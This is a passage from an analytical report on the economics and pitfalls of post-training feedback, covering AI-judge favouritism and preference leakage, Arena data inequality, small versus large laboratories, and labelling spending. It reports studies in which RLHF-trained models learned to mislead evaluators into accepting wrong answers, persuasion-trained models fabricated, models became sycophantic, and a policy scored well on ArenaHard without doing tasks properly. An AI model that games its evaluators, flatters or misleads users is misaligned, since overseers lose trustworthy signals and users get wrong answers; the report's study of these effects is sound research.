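| The writer had been trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama. Perhaps neither model is biased towards its student, or perhaps both are biased towards the same kinds of answers, in which case swapping one model for the other wouldn't reveal the bias.

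Leakage was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between answers that other models had written and the students learned from those choices through DPO. This setup is closer to ordinary AI feedback, and the result suggests that students pick up most of the bias by imitating a teacher's writing. Leakage is therefore less of a concern for a laboratory whose AI judge only labels answers than for one whose judge also writes them. Leakage grew with the share of AI-written data in the training set, and Li and colleagues found no clear safe level.

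The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but the students' styles differed enough for a small classifier to identify which of the three had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When the team had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human labels, changing the judge's instructions didn't reduce its bias, but calibrating its scores on a held-out set cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

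### Measuring a judge's favouritism

Models also favour answers from other models in their family, even without shared training data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers in 9,312 trials, with no model judging its own. A family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges. The effect did not shrink after adjusting for people's verdicts on the same pairs. By comparison, the typical gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of one public leaderboard was 1.09 points.

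A Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers to other models' simply because they are better, so this preference alone is a misleading measure of bias. By that measure, Qwen seemed biased by 16 points and Yi, another model family, seemed unbiased. When Awuni and colleagues held the answers fixed and changed the judge, both families showed a bias of 7.6 points.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a similar correction that a laboratory could copy. Suppose people prefer model A 52% of the time, unrelated AI judges prefer it 55% of the time, and a judge related to A prefers it 60% of the time. The related judge's rate is 8 points above the human rate and the unrelated judges' rate is 3 points above it, which leaves 5 points of favouritism.

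Other results vary widely. Each of the eight judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) favoured its own answers to medical questions, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable favouritism in any of three model families. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), training an AI dental hygiene coach on more Claude-written data did not make a Claude judge consistently more lenient towards it. In *CoEval* (2026), dropping every judge that shared a vendor with the model under test changed no rankings. A panel of judges from several vendors may reduce this bias, and a bias of a few points won't reorder models whose scores are far apart.

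Two versions of one model are similar in quality, so even a small bias in the judge matters. A general bias toward the model's family should mostly cancel out because both versions belong to it, but leakage won't if only one version was trained on the judge's data.

The usual remedy is to use one judge to supervise training and another for evaluation, as in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026). The second judge should come from a different vendor. Banerjee and colleagues used an extra judge, Qwen3.8-27B, as a cross-check, but it was related to the Qwen model that had labelled the training data, so its agreement is less reassuring than an unrelated judge's would be.

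*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a more convincing check. A researcher labelled 48 items blind, and a judge from another vendor scored the same items. The outside judge agreed with the researcher at least as well as the original judge did, and the original judge was more lenient. On 12 test tasks, the measured gain was 0.129 under the outside judge and 0.069 under the original, so favouritism by the original judge hadn't produced it.

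The test prompts can also bias the results. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks AI judges using conversations that another model writes. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh as a judge, and Opus rose from eleventh to third.

### Models that persuade their evaluators

People's verdicts can mislead in a similar way. The best-known evidence is the work by Wen and colleagues described earlier, in which people accepted more wrong answers to reading and programming questions after the model was trained with RLHF. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Across three experiments, the share of answers they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In one of the two reading experiments, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers, up from 41%.

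Those figures now need a large caveat. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories off so early that 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. Because of these two flaws, the policy could learn to make its answers convincing but not correct.

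Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the programming result.

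In a reply in the same post, Wen's team defend the set-up as realistic because many companies shorten inputs and people with little time can't check long sources. This fairly describes some labelling work, but the experiment is much weaker evidence about RLHF in general than about feedback from people who can't check the answer.

Later work has mostly studied models trained to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that when this training made models more persuasive, it also tended to make them less accurate. According to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding a model only for changing beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour such as fabrication, and a reward that also depended on how the model persuaded helped reduce it. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*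 (2026), models changed people's attitudes more after SFT on persuasive text, but a further round of preference training added nothing.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of top-rated responses by 48%, to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests one reason evaluators might miss the misleading language. Attempts to talk people into a wrong answer had about 1.8 times the odds of success when they included flattery, though this is only a correlation.

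It is therefore unclear how often ordinary labellers' feedback teaches a model to mislead them. A laboratory can test its own model by collecting 200 wrong answers from before the feedback training and 200 from after it, then asking a person whether each answer is correct. This sample is large enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of wrong answers judged correct. At $5 per verdict, the 400 verdicts cost $2,000.

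### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate rises but accuracy stays flat | The model has become more convincing, or only its tone has improved | Show people wrong answers from both versions and count how many they accept |
| Answers get longer | Labellers or the AI judge reward length | Compare answers of similar length and see whether the gain survives |
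| Only one judge finds a gain | That judge, or a relative, labelled or wrote the training data | Re-score the same answers with another vendor's judge and with people who don't know which model wrote them |
| User approval rises but expert testers object, as before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o | Users are rewarding flattery | Ask questions with and without a mistaken opinion, and count how often the answer gives way |
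| A judge's preferences seem unrelated to content | It is reacting to length or house style | Predict its verdicts from length and the writer's identity alone. In *Style over Substance* (2026), this scored 65.8, against 66.5 for a trained judge |
| Harmful answers fall but so does helpfulness | The model refuses too much | Count refusals of harmless requests |
| The gain disappears in a second run | The first result was luck | Retrain both versions with new seeds and test them on new prompts |

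## A large laboratory and a small one compared

A large laboratory can collect more reactions from its users in an afternoon than a small one collects in years, and it can pay several data vendors at once. It is hard to tell how much this improves its models, because large laboratories also have more computing power and better-paid staff.

### The same task at two speeds

Suppose the large laboratory's assistant handles a billion messages a day and the small laboratory's product handles 100,000. The small laboratory has $2 million a year for feedback. Suppose also that users of both products leave one heart per 1,000 messages, the rate in Meta's study.

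| Task | Large laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 100,000 hearts | 2.4 hours | 1,000 days |
| Run an A/B test with a million prompts per version | 3 minutes | 20 days |
| Detect a 10% rise in hearts | 5 minutes | 34 days |
| Detect a 2% rise in hearts | 2 hours | 800 days |

In practice, the large laboratory would run a test for longer than three minutes, because people who use an assistant on a Tuesday morning differ from those who use it on a Saturday night. Its practical advantage is that it can run many tests at once. It handles seven billion messages in a week, enough for more than 80 tests of the most demanding kind in the table, while the small laboratory would need over two years to finish one.

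A more frequent signal, such as whether users keep a suggested edit, would close much of this gap. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in the share of edits kept takes about 9,800 suggested edits per version. A product that suggests 100,000 edits a day produces enough for two versions in under five hours, though the test should still run for a week or so. Cursor, a much smaller company than Meta, benefits from this kind of signal.

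Prompts are less of a problem for the small laboratory than reactions. Even if only a tenth of its messages come from people who agree to share them, it gets 10,000 usable prompts a day, more than it can afford to have people judge. It will still see few examples of anything rare. A question that comes up once in a million messages reaches the large laboratory 1,000 times a day and the small one once every ten days.

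### Spending the $2 million

The best way to divide the small budget depends on the product. The plan below suits a laboratory whose users ask both everyday and medical questions. It uses prices from earlier sections and leaves out most salaries, which come out of a different budget.

| Item | Budget | Assumed price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by generalists | $540,000 | $8.64 per usable comparison, with checks | 62,500 comparisons |
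| Comparisons by doctors | $600,000 | $100 per usable comparison | 6,000 comparisons |
| AI judging | $20,000 | 1 cent per pair | About 2 million pairs |
| Checks on the AI judge | $30,000 | $5,000 per check | 6 checks |
| Blind evaluation by people | $196,000 | $24,500 per test | 8 tests |
| Test questions with known answers | $100,000 | $100 per question | 1,000 questions |
| Training runs | $250,000 | $25,000 per run | 10 runs |
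| Reserve | $264,000 | – | A second vendor, or more of whatever worked |

The generalists would work in three rounds of about 21,000 comparisons, each on answers from the latest model. The doctors' cost starts with the $60 of pay in the earlier example. The vendor's margin raises it to about $85, and discarding some of the work raises it to $100.

The laboratory spends only $20,000, or 1% of the money, on AI judging because synthetic data stopped helping after a few hundred dollars in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment. This budget lets it relabel 100,000 pairs almost 20 times as it improves the judge's instructions and the model changes.

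There is no budget for people to write ordinary example answers, since models can write them cheaply. Interconnects reports that Thomas Scialom, a post-training lead at Meta, said around the time of Llama 3.1 that he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences and RLHF rather than on example answers. People still have to write examples for work that models can't yet do.

Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, a small laboratory that went from 600 comparisons to 62,500 would get about 78% of the improvement that comes from going to 300,000. A large laboratory that bought 625,000 would get about 110% of the improvement at 300,000, if the formula holds that far beyond the range they tested. The small laboratory would therefore get about 70% of the large one's improvement with a tenth of the comparisons.

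The small laboratory is much further behind on experiments. A proper test of one batch takes four training runs, two with the batch and two without, so its ten runs are enough to test two batches, with two runs left over. It has only eight blind evaluations, each able to detect a true win rate of 52%, and should save them for decisions that would cost more than $24,500 to get wrong.

### What economic theory predicts

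If a product improves with use, more customers bring more data, which should make the product better and attract yet more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, model when this cycle protects the leading company. The 2020 working paper by Hagiu and Wright sets out the details. An incumbent and an entrant compete on price, and the value of each one's product to a customer is

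s + f(min(N, N*)).

Here s is the product's value without any customer data, N is the number of customers the company has learned from, and N* is the number beyond which the company learns nothing from additional customers. The function f converts what the company learns into value.

Suppose the incumbent's product is worth $10 a month without customer data and $15 once the company has learned all it can from that data. The entrant's product is worth $12 now and would be worth $17 with the same learning. At first the entrant has to charge at least $3 less than the incumbent to win a customer, and may lose money on every sale. If it can afford to do this until it has learned enough, its product will be worth $2 more than the incumbent's. But if customer data could add only $2 to the entrant's product, the product would be worth only $14 and never overtake the incumbent's.

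The size of the incumbent's lead in data therefore matters less than the shape of the two learning curves. A small laboratory has the best chance where learning levels off early, as it might for a tool that summarises one type of insurance claim. It can also raise s by starting from a good open model and buying judgements from labellers. In theory, its chances are worse where the incumbent keeps learning from its customers for years, because a company that wins customers in one period then finds it easier to win them in the next.

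Hagiu and Wright distinguish learning across users, as when Google Maps uses all drivers' data to predict traffic, from learning about one user, as when a thermostat adapts to its owner. Training on pooled thumbs-up ratings is learning across users, while an assistant that remembers a user's projects is learning about one user. Learning about one user discourages that person from switching, because a new product would have to start again. When a product learns in both ways, customers have a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose. For this reason, Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from network effects in search, even though anyone can switch to Bing for free.

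*Data-enabled learning*, an article for the consultancy Oxera, argues that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network. It also warns that forcing incumbents to share data can backfire, because companies that know they will have to share what they learn have less reason to offer customers low prices now.

Web search is the closest older market. According to Hagiu and Wright, Schaefer and colleagues (2018) found that search results improve with more data on past searches, and that personalised information is particularly valuable. That finding doesn't show how quickly the returns to extra data fall, and the rate probably depends on the query. A search engine soon has enough clicks to rank the results for "weather", but each extra click may still improve the results for a rare query. By the same reasoning, the large laboratory's traffic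 should help most with unusual requests, where improvements barely change average scores.

### Unequal shares of a public resource

A laboratory without a popular product can get some user data from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. On this site, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a widely watched ranking, and the companies whose models answer can collect the prompts.

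*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much data as leading academic and non-profit laboratories.

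Several practices widened the gap:

- Some companies tested many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. When Cohere, the company where many of the paper's authors work, went from one version to three, the proportion of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
- The site showed some companies' models far more often. The highest daily rate was 34% of contests for a model from Google or OpenAI, and 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka.
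- Companies that run their own models for the site see every prompt sent to them. Those that rely on another host often have to use public data or request 20% of the data involving their models.

Singh and colleagues then tested how training on Arena data affects a model's performance. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with SFT on about 166,000 examples each, varying only the share that came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a test built from difficult Arena prompts. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

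| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first 50,000 or so Arena examples raised the win rate by 19.2 points, and the next 67,000 raised it by 7.2. General knowledge didn't improve. The data was used for supervised fine-tuning rather than for learning from votes, so the experiment mostly shows the value of training on prompts like those in the test. Some of those prompts recur almost word for word, and 7.3% of the prompts sent to Cohere in December 2024 appeared again in January.

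Arena's operators dispute much of the paper. They point out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so a gain of 112% there (from 23.5% to 49.9%) doesn't show a similar gain on the site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but the objection is still strong, because a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena prompts. As the previous section described, Liu and colleagues' small policy did extremely well on ArenaHard without doing the tasks properly.

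The reply also says that open models make up 40.9% of the site's activity rather than 8.8%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' own total to 38.6%, which is close to the reply's figure.

The sharpest disagreement is about private testing. A company that submits many versions and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck. Cohere submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069. Arena correctly replied that this difference was within the margin of error, but a company with many attempts can exploit differences of that size. With a standard error of about 11 points, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

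Arena estimates that the advantage from testing several versions of a model is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and says that new votes after release soon remove it. It also says that any company can test several versions if the site has capacity, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response on Twitter didn't address the selective publication of scores. In its longer reply, Arena planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, if a company had tested more than ten versions.

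If the 27 versions really differ, the benefit isn't all luck, because testing them with the public helps a company find and release the best one. This may disadvantage a small laboratory more than the luck does, since fresh votes don't remove it. Cohere also has an interest in the findings, since it competes on the site and the study grew out of its belief that the site was showing its models too rarely.

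### What a small laboratory has achieved

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 by doing its own post-training on the base versions of Llama 3.1 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). It is a useful historical case because Meta's assistants share those base models. Meta had far more money, and experience from collecting 14 batches of comparisons for Llama 2 alone.

The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 across the team's tests, against 74.1 for Meta's own assistant, 69.6 for GPT-4o mini and 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It scored higher than Meta's model on safety (88.3 against 76.5) but lower on following precise instructions (83.2 against 88.0). The largest Tülu 3 averaged 80.7, a little below GPT-4o's 81.6. The team chose most of these tests before or during development, which probably favoured its own model, but it also kept a separate set that it didn't look at until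 the end.

The results for the largest model show what each stage of training contributed:

| Measure | After SFT | After DPO on comparisons | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (AI-judged preference) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

Training the model on comparisons made its answers much more appealing to an AI judge but made it slightly worse at mathematics and safety. A small laboratory that measured only preference would have missed both declines.

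The project shows that a small team could match a large company's post-training on standard tests in 2024. Its success depended on Meta giving away the base models. Users may also have judged the assistants differently than the tests did. At the time, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data, so outsiders could not check what the leaders had done differently.

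*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a successor that also uses the institute's own base model. The team found that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made its own model worse. It then paired each of those answers with a worse one and trained on the pairs with DPO. The idea, called delta learning, is that a model learns more from the gap between two answers than from the quality of either one. A small laboratory can produce such pairs without labellers by taking one answer from a strong model and another from a weak one.

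The method can also transfer the stronger model's faults. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The model's DPO stage used 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations. After this stage, the model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. Yang and colleagues used different tests and found that most of Olmo's sycophancy was already present after SFT, so the size of the effect depends on the test.

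At a cent each, 260,000 pairs would cost about $2,600. Checking whether they had made the model more sycophantic would probably cost more.

### The four-month lag

Open-weight and closed models give a rougher comparison between poor and rich laboratories. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On the index used for the estimate, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

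The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier. Given the margin of error, Kimi's score could be anywhere from about 148 to 159, so the lag for any one model is approximate.

The lag also varies by task and date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025, about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026.

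A short lag might seem to show that users' feedback matters little, since most open-weight developers have fewer users than OpenAI. The comparison can't support that conclusion, or the opposite one, because too much else differs:

- Computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. This alone could produce a lag.
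- Staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, that is about twice as much.
- Copying. A weaker laboratory can train on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. About 4 billion are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model.

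Copying makes the lag an especially misleading measure of the value of user feedback. If Anthropic uses its customers' reactions to improve Claude, and another company trains on Claude's answers, the second company gets part of the benefit without having the customers. The lag could then stay short even if user feedback is very valuable.

Openness is also a poor proxy for size. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba are all large companies that have released open-weight models. The index also measures benchmark performance, which is weak evidence of whether an assistant is candid or pleasant to use, and user feedback might matter most for those qualities.

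A better test would give two teams the same base model and computing power, and let only one learn from a large product's users. Tülu 3 held the base model constant but controlled for little else. The closest published experiment is probably the one in *CharacterFlywheel*, which compared newer user prompts with older ones, but within a single large company.

### What money buys and what users supply

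More money buys a laboratory a better place in vendors' queues and more chances to get the data right. Interconnects put the cost of data for fine-tuning a leading model at more than $10 million in the Llama 3.1 period, enough for 20 contracts of $500,000. The small laboratory's budget for generalists covers about one. If each contract has an even chance of improving the model, the small laboratory has a 50% chance of getting no improvement. For a large laboratory that signs four contracts, that chance falls to about 6%, provided the contracts don't share the same flaw.

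Laboratories also need money for experiments. Epoch AI finds that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs. The large laboratory can try a new labelling question on six models in a week, while the small one can do only ten runs in a year.

Users supply real problems, reports of whether an answer worked, and evidence of faults that nobody thought to test for, all of which are harder to buy. A labeller can invent a question about a rejected visa application but doesn't have to live with the result. Public prompts only partly replace what users supply. Arena restricts prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many contracts and reports. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek but none about Chaucer.

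For some tasks, a laboratory can make comparisons without users or labellers. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. An engineer asks a model for the poem once with the rule and once without it, attaches both answers to the full request, and marks the one written with the rule as preferred. For mathematics, the engineer can similarly pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

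| What the large laboratory has | What the small one can use instead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Its own large base model | An open-weight model | The developer may stop releasing new versions |
| Millions of hearts and thumbs | Kept edits or other frequent signals, and labellers who judge real users' prompts | Labellers don't know how things turned out |
| Human comparisons on every topic | An AI judge, a public dataset such as HelpSteer3, or a ready-made reward model | Other people's comparisons fit its model's answers less well, and the judge has its own biases |
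| Many contracts for precise or technical work | Pairs built from rules or known answers | These cover only requirements that a program can check |
| Large teams improving its answers | Pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model | Faults can transfer, and the stronger model's owner may object |
| Dozens of live tests at once | One longer live test, blind evaluation by people, or a public site such as Arena | Each result takes longer, and Arena's users may want different things |

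For a small laboratory that serves one profession, the most valuable purchase may be a few thousand comparisons of answers to its own customers' questions, made by people in that profession. A large laboratory could buy the same comparisons, but it has hundreds of other professions to cover.

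## Does cheap AI feedback change what laboratories choose?

As AI judgements get cheaper, laboratories will probably buy more of them. They may not spend less on people, since that depends on whether people and AI judges do the same job. The best-documented vendor of human work is growing quickly.

### The buying rule

Suppose a laboratory can buy human judgements at a price pH and AI judgements at a price pA. Let QH be the improvement in measured quality from one more human judgement, and QA the improvement from one more AI judgement. The laboratory gets the most from a fixed budget when

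QH / pH = QA / pA.

If the left side is larger, a dollar spent on people achieves more than a dollar spent on AI, so the laboratory should shift spending from AI judgements to human ones until the two sides are equal. The gap closes because each extra judgement of one type adds less than the last. If the price of an AI judgement falls from 10 cents to 1 cent, the right side becomes ten times as large, and the laboratory buys more AI judgements.

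Cheap AI feedback affects spending on human labellers differently depending on the work they do. If they label the same ordinary pairs of responses as the AI judge, the two are substitutes. At the earlier price ratio of about 130 to 1, a human comparison is then worth buying only if it improves the model at least as much as 130 AI comparisons.

If AI feedback requires human work, the two are complements. Suppose an expert must write a new $50 rubric for every 1,000 AI verdicts. At 10 cents per verdict, each set of one rubric and 1,000 verdicts costs $150, so a budget of $150,000 buys 1,000 sets and the experts receive $50,000. At 1 cent per verdict, a set costs $60, so the same budget buys 2,500 sets and the experts receive $125,000.

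Most real cases fall between these extremes, and economists describe them with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When AI judgements become 1% cheaper relative to human ones, the number of AI judgements a laboratory buys for each human one rises by about σ%. If σ is constant, a tenfold fall in the AI price multiplies the ratio of AI spending to human spending by 10^(σ − 1). The table applies this formula to a $1 million budget that the laboratory split equally between AI and human judgements before the price fell.

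| σ | Spending on people after the price falls | Spending on AI judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $91,000 | $909,000 |
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.5 | $760,000 | $240,000 |

With a fixed budget, spending on people falls only if σ is above 1. If the budget grows, spending on people can rise even as their share falls. For example, if σ is 2 and the laboratory raises its total budget to $10 million, people receive $909,000, nearly twice what they got before, although their share drops from 50% to 9%.

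The fixed-budget experiment by Banerjee and colleagues suggests that σ is high for ordinary comparisons, because cheap synthetic pairs could replace human ones at low budgets. But the results don't fit the buying rule perfectly. Under the rule, once synthetic data stopped helping, the next dollar should have gone to human comparisons, and a mixture should have beaten either source alone, but almost no mixture did. The rule assumes that a laboratory can combine the two sources without making either less useful, which may not be true when engineers mix two styles of answer in one training run.

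In that experiment, people only chose between answers. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue argues that expert data becomes more valuable as models improve, because a small gain can take a model from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it. Suppose an AI agent has to get ten steps of an insurance claim right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, improving one step to 100% raises the share of claims it completes from 35% to 39%. If the other nine steps are already at 99%, the same improvement from 90% to 100% raises the share from 82% to 91%, so an expert dataset for that step is worth more than twice as much to the better model. This argument is based on how jobs work, without measurements of what laboratories gain from such data.

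### Reasons other than price

Speed can matter more than the price of a label. Suppose a team of 20 researchers costs $100,000 a week, and human labels take four weeks while an AI judge takes one night. If the team has no other work, waiting for the human labels costs nearly $400,000, almost as much as Lambert's example of a smaller labelling contract. Most teams have other work, so the cost is lower, but a laboratory racing to release a model may care more about the delay than the money.

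A fast judge also keeps the data on-policy, because it can score answers within an hour of the policy generating them, while a vendor's labellers may still be judging last month's version. Engineers can also rerun the same judge later if they control it. Banerjee and colleagues used only open-weight models, partly because a company might update a proprietary one during the experiment.

Secrecy is another reason to use an AI judge, because a laboratory can run one on its own computers without showing an unreleased model to an outside company. Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach described earlier, but OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The risk of leaks was evidently not decisive for those two. Mercor said the effect on customers' and contractors' data was "very limited".

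A laboratory that uses an AI judge also avoids the disputes over pay and sudden dismissals described earlier, but the workers lose their labelling income.

All these advantages are largest for judgements that a laboratory needs quickly and in bulk, and much smaller for a rubric that an expert writes once and engineers use for months.

### Who pays for missed errors

The buying rule uses measured quality, so it leaves out harm that the laboratory's tests miss. This is the basis of a safety argument against AI feedback. A laboratory keeps all the money it saves on labels, but users and the public bear much of the harm if the cheaper labels make the model worse in ways nobody measured.

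Suppose a laboratory replaces 100,000 human comparisons at $5 each with AI judgements at a cent each, saving about $500,000. The AI judge makes more errors that the tests miss, and these eventually cause $1.5 million of harm, for example through bad medical advice. If the laboratory bears a fifth of that, through lost customers and legal claims, its share is $300,000. It comes out $200,000 ahead, while society as a whole is $1 million worse off. In general, the laboratory gains by switching whenever

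saving > share of harm it bears × extra harm.

The laboratory may underestimate even its own share, because its tests didn't reveal the problem.

The main reply is that human labellers also miss errors, so only the difference between the two sources matters. If human comparisons would lead to $2 million of harm and AI comparisons to $1.5 million, switching to AI reduces harm as well as labelling costs. This is realistic, because people often overlook confident mistakes, and in the Google experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model trained on AI labels gave harmless answers more often than the one trained on human labels.

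The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that hires hurried labellers instead of careful ones, so it is a stronger argument for paying for better checks than for using human labels in particular. But AI judges carry an extra risk, because one judge can repeat the same mistake across millions of labels.

The saving on labels is too small to tempt the richest laboratories much. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the six months to June 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $500,000 about every eight minutes. If such a company accepts worse labels, it is more likely to be saving time than money. The $500,000 saving would be much more tempting to a small laboratory with a feedback budget of $2 million a year.

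### What Mercor's revenue shows

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from AI model developers. Mercor has told potential investors that its largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

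The $614 million was 70% more than Mercor's revenue for all of 2025, which was therefore about $361 million. If half of that came in the first six months, revenue more than tripled in a year.

Gross revenue includes the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. Outlook Business, citing a Bloomberg report, says contractors receive 60–70% of what customers pay. For the first half of 2026, that would be $368 million to $430 million.

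The later figures come mostly from the company itself:

| Figure | Date | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue of $2 billion a year | June 2026 | A post by Mercor's chief executive |
| $250 million of gross sales in one month, or $3 billion a year | Announced November 2026 | Another post by the chief executive |
| $750 million raised at a valuation of $20 billion | 10 November 2026 | Mercor's announcement |

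CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports the funding, and NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) quotes the chief executive's latest post. The $3 billion is the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, not revenue earned over a year. The research firm Sacra also estimates $3 billion at the end of October, but it may have relied on some of the same company statements.

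A vendor can grow by taking customers from its rivals, so Mercor's figures alone don't show that total spending on people is rising. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, which gave Meta's competitors a reason to use other vendors. But customers switching vendors probably can't explain all of Mercor's growth. Sacra puts Mercor's annual revenue rate at $760 million at the end of 2025, so it rose by about $2.2 billion in the next ten months. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, had expected only $2 billion of revenue in all of 2025.

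Little information is available about the other vendors. Scale AI's expected revenue of $2 billion would have been more than double its 2024 revenue of about $870 million, but it was a forecast. NDTV cites a Forbes estimate that values Surge AI at about $24 billion, but that figure mainly reflects what investors think Surge will earn.

Some of Mercor's recent growth also came from outside the laboratories. Its chief executive says that growth has accelerated as ordinary companies start to test and train their own models, and that the number of customers has more than doubled in a year to over 100. Mercor hasn't said how much of the increase since June came from model developers.

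Mercor's growth makes it unlikely that AI feedback has made laboratories' spending on human work collapse. We can't tell from it whether people and AI judges are complements, because laboratories' budgets have also grown. As in the example with a $10 million budget, spending on people can rise while its share of the budget falls. The number of human judgements could also be falling while spending rises, if each one costs more. The $559 million from model developers would pay for 430 million comparisons at $1.30 each, but only 5.6 million at $100.

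### Do labels cost three times as much as computing?

A widely cited blog post by Zhu and Kang, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, suggests that human data has become the largest cost of training a leading model. They added up the estimated 2024 revenues of data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the estimated computing cost of training six models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

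The labelling total covers everything the vendors sold in a year, including trial batches, data that customers threw away, and work for customers who made none of the six models, but the computing total covers only the final training runs. Zhu and Kang say in a footnote that they left out earlier research and the cost of building data centres.

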